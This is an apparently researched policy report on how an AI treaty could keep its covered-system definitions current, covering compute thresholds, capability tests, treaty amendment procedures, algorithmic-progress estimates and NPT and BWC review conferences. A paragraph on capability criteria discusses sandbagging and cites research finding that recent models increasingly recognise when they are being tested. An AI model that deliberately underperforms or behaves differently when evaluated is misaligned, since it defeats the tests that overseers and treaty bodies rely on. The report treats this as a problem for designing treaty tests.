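# Keeping an AI treaty's definitions current: periodic review conferences and standing technical bodies

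## What an AI treaty has to define, and how treaties are changed

Under proposed AI treaties, states would limit or supervise the development of the most advanced AI systems, much as existing treaties limit chemical weapons or ozone-depleting gases. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a number of proposals that researchers and campaigners have published since 2023. Any such treaty needs a covered-system definition, which specifies the AI systems, training runs or chips that the treaty's obligations apply to. Drafters usually base this definition on a number or a test.

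Numerical thresholds and tests both become outdated, because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same hardware. If a treaty sets a threshold and gives nobody authority to change it, the parties will still be bound by it years later, whether or not it identifies the dangerous systems. Drafters therefore have to decide who may change the definition and how many governments must agree before a change binds them. They could leave changes to a conference of all the parties that meets every few years, or give some of that work to a permanent technical body that operates between conferences.

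### Compute thresholds and capability criteria

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations chips perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models in a "systemic risk" class if their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Most proposals for international agreements set lower thresholds, and the lowest that Scholefield and colleagues found was 10²¹ FLOP.

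Compute thresholds are appealing largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute before a training run starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars, so the rule does not affect universities and small firms. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though the link is loose. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the ability then seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Algorithmic progress loosens the link further, because better methods and data lower the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends pairing it with a mechanism for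 updating the number.

A capability criterion is a test of what a system can do. Drafters can use one instead of a compute threshold or alongside it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for that ability by having novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate.

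Testing a model's abilities comes closer to measuring the actual danger than counting operations does, but it is harder to turn into law. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a prompt can shift a result significantly. They also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Evaluators also can only test a system that exists, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training begins.

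A proposal of November 2026 falls somewhere between the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. Developers would commit to not crossing an agreed score until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quickly objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which by itself lowers their perplexity per token. Anthropic's models would therefore reach a fixed limit before equally capable models from OpenAI. Scoring per character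 of text would probably remove most of the distortion, but someone would have to write and maintain that rule.

### Where in the treaty the number goes

Treaties tend to have layers that differ in how hard they are to change. The articles set out purposes and obligations. Annexes hold lists and figures, and technical procedures cover matters such as measurement, reporting and inspection. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II defines a chemical weapon, the Annex on Chemicals lists particular substances, and the Verification Annex governs how compliance is checked.

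A treaty could put its compute threshold in an article, an annex or its technical procedures. If a threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP were in an article, every government would know what it had signed, but the figure would be as hard to change as the ban or licensing duty itself. If it were in an annex, the article would refer only to "covered systems", and the parties could agree on a lighter procedure for changing the figure. It would be easiest to revise in the technical procedures, but a figure that determines which companies need permission to operate is hard to call merely technical.

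The counting rules also affect who is covered, though they look more technical. No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, while the EU AI Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train and another 4 × 10²⁴ to refine would fall below a 10²⁵ threshold if only pre-training counted. Its total under the EU method would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the rule would apply. An official who controlled only the counting method could therefore widen or narrow the treaty's coverage without changing the threshold.

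### The legal routes for change

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the general law on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Its rules on amendment apply unless a treaty has its own.

Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. All contracting states must be notified of a proposal, and each has a right to take part in the decision on it and in any negotiation. The process then resembles making a new treaty. An international conference adopts the text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Each government then gives its consent, commonly by ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

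An amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it, and the old text continues to apply between that party and the others. Suppose ten states have agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and later vote to lower it to 10²⁴. If three of them never ratify the change, the old number still governs 24 of the 45 pairs of states, more than half, and developers in those three countries may train models with ten times as much compute as their competitors elsewhere before any duty applies. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a smaller group to change the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit it and the change does not harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A few willing states could use it to adopt a stricter threshold early, but that threshold would not bind the others.

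The parties can also agree on what the text means without changing it. Article 31(3)(a) requires interpreters to take account of "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on a treaty's interpretation or application. The fullest guide to such agreements is the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), a set of conclusions drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law. Under the conclusions, an agreement need not be legally binding to be taken into account, but it must reflect a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. It can widen or narrow the range of possible readings. Parties who agree on a reading are presumed to be interpreting the treaty, not amending it.

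The choice of words in an AI treaty therefore matters. Parties could plausibly agree that "training compute" includes fine-tuning, or that the meaning of "advanced AI system" changes with the technology, but they could hardly agree to read a threshold of 10²⁵ as 10²⁴.

Drafters who want to change numbers quickly have to write a special procedure into the treaty from the start. This procedure, generally called simplified change, lets a change to an annex, list or number take effect without new ratification. States consent to the procedure once, when they join, and then accept the changes it produces. Governments have long disagreed about how widely to use it. In comments collected by the United Nations, Mali held that certain categories of treaty should provide for simplified amendment. Mexico wanted it to be the exception, kept for technical annexes to framework treaties, and added that organs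 whose members include states outside a treaty should not consider amendments to it. On Mexico's view, a compute threshold would qualify only if it is a technical matter, which is disputed.

Under tacit acceptance, one form of simplified change, a change binds states unless they object within a fixed period. The best-known example is in shipping. According to *Conventions*, a web page from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, older maritime treaties required acceptances from a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, before an amendment took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 safety-at-sea convention between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 replacement, known as SOLAS, uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment now counts as accepted after two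 years, a period that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten to one, unless objections come from more than a third of governments or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The tonnage rule gives big shipping nations blocking power in proportion to what they have at stake, and an AI treaty could similarly weight objections by computing capacity.

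An opt-out lets one government exempt itself from a change that still goes ahead for the rest. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on the spread of disease, allow this. The US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced the country's formal rejection of amendments that the organization's members had adopted the year before. Opt-outs protect consent, but they leave states bound by different rules, as ordinary amendment does. If a treaty is meant to restrain a handful of countries with large AI industries, an opt-out by just one of them could defeat the change.

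### Defining by purpose

Some treaties avoid much of this trouble by basing their central prohibition on a general-purpose criterion instead of lists or numbers. Such a criterion defines items by their intended use, so it covers new ones without naming them. The clearest case is Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, which administers the convention. Its definition of chemical weapons includes all toxic chemicals and their precursors unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry. That exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. The ban therefore already covers any new nerve agent invented for use as a weapon.

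The convention also has lists, called schedules, that identify chemicals for verification. The OPCW (2019) notes in its edition of the schedules that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An outdated schedule therefore leaves a gap in inspections but does not narrow the prohibition.

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its subject by intent, and analysts disagree about how well this has worked. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, call the definition resilient and able to adapt to future technology. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in the same essay competition, acknowledges that the definition's breadth is a strength but argues that new technology is outpacing it, leaving an "accountability vacuum". A broad definition settles in principle what a ban covers, but it gives inspectors little to count.

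A ban on AI systems *intended* for mass harm would leave a gap that mostly doesn't arise with chemistry. It would cover a government that trains a model to design pathogens, but not a company that means well and loses control of its model, which is one of the risks these treaty proposals aim to reduce. An AI treaty could therefore use a general-purpose criterion for part of its definition, but it would still need a threshold or a test for deciding whom to inspect.

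### Review conferences and technical bodies

A review conference is a meeting of all the parties, usually every five years, that examines how a treaty is working and normally decides by consensus. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced on the UN disarmament office's page *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls for one five years after entry into force, or sooner on request. A conference's legal powers depend mainly on the treaty. Under the UN General Assembly conclusions, a conference decision may amount to an agreed interpretation if it expresses real agreement on substance, whatever its form. Changing the text still requires an amendment or a simplified procedure.

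A standing technical body is a permanent expert group or secretariat that works between conferences. Its power can take four forms, which differ most in what happens when governments fail to act.

| Role | What the body does about an outdated threshold | If governments do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reports that the number no longer fits | The old number stands |
| Propose | Sends governments a specific new number to vote on | The old number stands |
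| Decide subject to veto | Sets a new number, which governments can block within a fixed period | The new number takes effect |
| Decide finally | Sets a new number, with no further step for governments | The new number takes effect |

The labels can mislead a little, because a body that may only propose has considerable power if governments can vote only on its proposals, and a veto that needs a two-thirds majority is weak. Experts' views bind nobody unless the treaty grants such powers. Under the UN General Assembly conclusions, a state's silence about an expert body's reading of a treaty is not presumed to be acceptance.

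### Speed and legitimacy

Two standards help in judging these arrangements. The first is speed, meaning the time between a definition ceasing to fit and a corrected one binding the parties. This includes the time needed to notice the problem and agree on a remedy, as well as the legal wait at the end. The 18 to 24 months that the IMO reports is quick for a treaty, but it covers only the time after governments have a finished amendment in front of them. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want compute thresholds revised as often as every couple of months.

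The three parts of legitimacy are state consent, accountability and competence. Consent can be specific, as when a parliament ratifies a new threshold, or general, as when a state joins a treaty knowing that others may later change the annex. General consent is weaker if the later change is large. Accountability means that governments and the public can find out who made a decision and why, and can get it reversed. Competence means that the decision-makers understand the technology well enough to set a sensible threshold. Diplomats at a conference usually have the strongest claim to consent but a weaker one to competence, and the reverse is true of a panel of engineers. Engineers from the companies that the threshold would regulate may be fully competent and still have a stake in where it is set.

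## How fast a compute threshold or capability test goes out of date

How often governments would have to change a treaty's compute threshold depends mainly on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed to build a model with the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold set just low enough to cover every dangerous model will start to miss some almost at once. Researchers have estimated this rate in several ways, and their estimates imply that governments would need to review the threshold anywhere from every few months to about every two years.

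### Why the required compute falls

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the compute saved by better data from the compute saved by better training recipes, meaning model designs and training procedures. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public body of text, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

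If the compute savings from better training methods and better data multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is probably too low for the models a treaty would cover, because the largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and Patel and Han could use only public methods and data. A treaty that restricted research on training methods but not work on data would leave out the larger source of savings, at least at this scale.

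### Estimates of the yearly rate

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, the widest range in recent work. The paper, by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The range combines estimates from three separate works, so it does not show the uncertainty of a single measurement.

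Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a direct estimate. Their difficulty was that no benchmark stays useful for long. Old models score near zero on new benchmarks, and new models score near 100% on old ones. They therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

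A second formula, C = s ln F + q, relates capability C to training compute F. The slope s measures how much capability rises with compute, and q measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of s comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

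The result depends heavily on the slope. The first two LLaMA families imply annual savings of about fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to discard it, so their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

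*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a separate, lower estimate of about 3.5-fold a year. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, based on how many hours a person would need. Central estimates of between 3.5-fold and 9-fold a year therefore seem reasonable for the years up to 2025. Drafters should also plan for 60-fold, but need not expect it.

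Evidence from 2026 suggests the pace may have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own computer code. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The faster fall does not mean that algorithmic progress is seven times faster, since loss also falls when a company uses more compute.

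The acceleration may also be temporary. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. On that reading, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Two broad capability indexes also show no matching break. METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, has since tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

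Even if gw is right, the episode shows a problem for treaties with fixed review dates. Compute savings that build up unnoticed for two years and then take effect within a few months can make a threshold obsolete between reviews, even when the average rate of change looks manageable.

### From a yearly rate to a review interval

Let g be the factor by which the required compute falls each year. A threshold of T would then have to fall to

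T / gᵗ

after t years to cover models with the same abilities. One draft AI treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it above 10²². With g = 3, an ability that first took 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, because 3⁵ is 243. A developer could then build the banned kind of model without reaching even the monitoring line. The required compute passes that line after about 4.2 years if g is 3, and after 1.1 years if g is 60.

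The same reasoning gives the longest tolerable gap between revisions. Suppose governments accept that the threshold may drift until it is k times too high. The error after t years is gᵗ, so they must correct it before gᵗ exceeds k. Taking logarithms gives a maximum interval of

t = ln k / ln g

The table applies this to an accepted error of tenfold (k = 10).

| Yearly saving (g) | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Longest interval for a tenfold error | Error after five years |
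|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 243-fold |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 15 months | about 7,800-fold |
| 9 | 2.1 years | 13 months | about 59,000-fold |
| 60 | 1.1 years | under 7 months | about 780 million-fold |

A conference that met every five years could keep the error within tenfold only if g were below about 1.6, which is lower than almost all the estimates. Tolerating a larger error does not help much, because the allowable interval between conferences grows only with the logarithm of k. Accepting a hundredfold error instead of a tenfold one only doubles the interval.

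The interval also has to include the time governments take to act. If an AI treaty needed 18 months, as the quicker maritime amendments do, and g were 3, only about seven months of the 2.1 years would remain for noticing the problem and agreeing on a new number. At g = 6, the new number would be more than ten times too high on the day it took effect, unless the parties had set it low enough to allow for the delay.

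Drafters could instead write a falling schedule into the treaty, so that the threshold drops each year unless the parties agree to stop it. But they would have to guess in advance how quickly the compute needed for a given capability would fall. If the schedule assumed a threefold yearly saving and the true figure were sixfold, the threshold would be 32 times too high after five years. If progress were slower than expected, the treaty would cover models that nobody had meant to restrict.

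A technical body could watch for changes in the pace of capability growth, though not very reliably. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method detected a doubling of that pace within two or three months under moderately noisy conditions. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That is good enough to trigger a closer look, but a threshold that moved automatically on such a signal would often move when growth had not accelerated.

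### What the calculation leaves out

A treaty could itself slow algorithmic progress. Barnett describes a scheme that would restrict both large training runs and research that raises general AI capabilities. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would probably be necessary to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Inspectors might track researchers and interview them regularly, which is easier while few people can advance the field. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

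Limits on computing power might also lower g without restricting ideas. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers need compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute grows more slowly. If all research and training compute grew half as fast, the time horizon of AI agents would also grow half as fast. The model assumes that the bottleneck is experiments rather than researchers' labour, so it excludes a surge driven by AI systems improving their own software. Under that assumption, a treaty that froze research compute would keep its own threshold current for longer.

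Officials would find the new value of g hard to measure, however, because existing estimates rely on a steady supply of new models, which a ban on large runs would reduce. Companies could keep finding better methods without using them in a frontier model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn of this build-up in their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once after leaving the agreement. Until then, the threshold would look safe to officials who judged it by the models actually built.

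Parties also cannot keep lowering a threshold indefinitely, because as the required compute shrinks, dangerous training becomes possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. Barnett concludes that regulating compute would probably be infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics chip is enough for dangerous training. A quicker amendment procedure helps the parties keep lowering the threshold, but only while there are still few enough clusters to inspect.

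### The pressure to raise the threshold

Growing training budgets have the opposite effect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, frontier runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many that are no more dangerous than those already in wide use. Regulators then spend time on paperwork for harmless systems, and companies can fairly complain. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and review it periodically.

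These opposing recommendations rest on different aims. The threshold has to fall if a treaty is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, but it has to rise with the frontier if the treaty is meant to cover only the few most advanced models. A technical body told only to keep the threshold "up to date" could justify moving it in either direction, so the treaty has to state which aim the threshold serves. The treaty could also set two thresholds, a low one for reporting and a higher one for stricter duties, each revised separately.

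### When training compute measures less of what matters

Changing a compute threshold helps only while training compute remains a fair guide to ability, and developers can now improve models in several ways that aren't included in a count of pretraining operations. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A treaty could add this compute to the total, but that would make the counting rule more complicated.

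Compute used at run time is harder to include. "Reasoning" models work through a problem before they answer, and their results improve when they are allowed to run for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that ability would come from ever larger pretraining. The same trained model can be more or less capable depending on how much compute its user gives it, and training records will not show the difference. Monitoring its use would be a much larger task than monitoring training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. He adds that run-time gains big enough to be dangerous might still require a large cluster that inspectors already watch.

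Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and ability. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, and another developer uses 10²³ to train a small one on its answers, the small model has some of the large model's ability but falls well below a 10²⁴ threshold. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so their sixfold figure does not include the reduction in compute from distillation. The treaty could count the large model's compute as well, but inspectors would then have to trace where the small model's training data came from. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to avoid a threshold, along with fine-tuning and spreading one run across several reporting boundaries.

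A body that can change only the number could do little about this. It would also need authority over the counting rules, and perhaps the power to replace the measure, as US officials eventually did with an older measure of computer speed in export controls.

### How capability criteria age

A capability criterion, such as a rule covering models that can help a novice make a biological weapon, applies however little compute a model took to train. Its description of the danger can therefore stay in force for years, but the tests used to show whether a model meets it go out of date much faster.

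Most benchmarks saturate, meaning that leading models score close to the maximum and the results no longer separate them. Ho and colleagues say recent benchmarks usually last one to two years, and sometimes only months. Broader measures have run into a similar problem. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that METR's chart of time horizons, which he called the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. Combining many benchmarks into one index postpones the problem, but the scores are hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and a parliament would find it hard to ratify a limit in such units.

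A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computing it may use to answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required models that cost more to run. A model could therefore pass a safety test on a small computing budget and fail it a year later because a user could afford more computing. The treaty would have to set a testing budget and raise it as computing became cheaper, even though a capability criterion was supposed to avoid such numerical updates.

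Parties to a treaty would still have much to agree on, because companies' existing criteria differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that leading developers have set for themselves. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm would result, so the same model might reach one and not the other. Companies also often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check.

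Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit for misuse: expected harm, or the number of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage each one does. A harm limit would not saturate as a benchmark does, but it would need constant re-estimation, and the inputs are poor. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues would base the threshold on the rate of progress and ask whether a new model breaks the previous trend.

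Developers who know what a test contains can also train a model to avoid a failing score without removing the dangerous ability. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so selectively, it would have to recognise when it is being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note from METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 tests of models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and 36 of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looked fake. This suggests that a published test will lose value even if nobody changes it, though it is not evidence that the models sandbagged. A treaty body would need to keep its tests partly secret and replace them regularly, and governments would then have to accept results that they could not fully inspect.

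### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal to base common limits on perplexity is partly an answer to these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should then track progress in general, and measuring it doesn't depend on a fixed list of questions that models can exhaust. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea and hoped that the field could agree on common limits.

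One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold in a treaty is that it still covers a model when better methods let a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the operations. For pretraining, the parties would not need to estimate g.

Kaplan replied in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by choosing a different training set-up or test format, and a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary also gives figures and capability index scores for four OpenAI models.

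| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question, since a limit per token might bind its models first, but the comparison uses only models from its competitor OpenAI. The comparison also fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while reasoning and other later stages of training brought most of OpenAI's progress. If governments had set a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level in 2023, it would have appeared to hold for most of that time as the models became far more capable.

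A perplexity limit could then have failed quickly. The gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is about 0.028, which would take about 15 months to close at OpenAI's pace before February 2026 and about two months at its pace since. The parties would not need to lower the limit as methods improved, but they would have very little time to decide what to do when developers reached it.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can influence the number. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. Larsen and colleagues, who describe this trick, say auditors would notice it. Subtler tricks, such as training for an objective other than predicting the next token, would be harder to classify. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps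 to retrain a model briefly to bring out hidden ability. Companies currently measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

Kaplan would combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models. A combination is harder to game than a single score, but its parts go out of date at different rates, and someone has to decide how to weight them. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults because they think a flawed standard can be improved once it exists. They support it only if a reasonable third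 party adjudicates it, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

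## The five-year review conferences of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties

Governments that met only every five years would revise a compute threshold too slowly, even if they agreed every time. They also often fail to agree, as the history of two older treaties shows. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and obliges all its other parties to do without them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans an entire class of weapons. The NPT's recent conferences have mostly failed. The BWC's conferences are the best example of governments keeping a definition current by agreeing on what it means.

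### What the treaties provide

Article VIII of the NPT, reproduced on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, covers both review and amendment. It calls for a conference five years after entry into force to check that the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised". A majority of the parties can call another at each later five-year interval. Nothing in the article lets these conferences change the treaty.

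Amendment is much harder. Any party may propose a change, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. Approval then takes a majority of all the parties (96 of the current 191). That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that was on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, when the proposal was circulated. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Each nuclear-weapon state can therefore block a change either in the vote or by not ratifying.

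One definition in the NPT depends on a fixed date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. Keeping the date fixed makes sense because moving it would reward countries for building new arsenals. A compute threshold under the same amendment rule would be just as hard to change, but there would be no similar reason to keep it fixed.

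Article XII of the BWC, as UNODA reproduces it, requires the review to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", a duty that the NPT lacks. The article required only one conference, and the parties established the regular cycle through later decisions. In the BWC's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), they agreed to hold a review conference at least every five years.

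An NPT conference has made a decision with direct legal effect once, in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Article X required them to decide, 25 years after entry into force, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods, and it let a majority of them decide. The treaty gives ordinary review conferences neither a specific question to decide nor a voting rule.

### How consensus works

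The NPT's parties adopt review documents by consensus, so a text passes if no state formally objects. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, describes the process from inside the 2026 conference. The conference president, a diplomat from one of the parties, controls the draft and revises it after talking to delegations. Square brackets mark disputed wording. On the last day, governments at home usually decide what they can accept. The president may then propose adopting the text, which forces any opponent to object in front of the other delegations. Delegations dislike being the only one blamed for wrecking an agreement, so a text can pass even when many are unhappy with it.

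If the text passes, it is mainly a set of political commitments. It can also count as an agreed interpretation of the treaty, but not as an amendment.

If a review conference adopts no text, the law stays as it was. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying after the latest failure that the "legal commitments and obligations under this Treaty remain". That default is reassuring when the existing obligations still fit the problem. But if an AI treaty's compute threshold were outdated, the default would favour any state that preferred the old number, because that state would only have to prevent agreement.

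### The NPT's record since 2010

The NPT's parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. Godsberg, in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*, reported that it combined a review of past commitments with a plan of action, much of which negotiators had watered down. The previous conference, in 2005, had produced no such document.

In 2015 the dispute was over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Arab states led by Egypt insisted that the meeting could go ahead with or without Israel, and the United States would not accept that wording. The next review was due in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed it until August 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and it rejected references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

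The BWC's ninth conference was also delayed. It was due "not later than 2021", according to the final document of the BWC Review Conference (2022), but met at the end of 2022. Such delays matter more for a numerical threshold than for a general ban. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a two-year postponement would by itself put a compute threshold out of date by a further factor of nine.

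After the third failure, in 2026, the NPT's parties will next have a chance to agree on an outcome at the 2031 conference, 21 years after they last did so. The Netherlands and other states proposed moving that conference up to 2030. Elbahtimy reports that the proposal also needed consensus and did not get it.

### The 2026 conference

The eleventh NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of February, for the second time in less than eight months. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran becoming one of 35 conference vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

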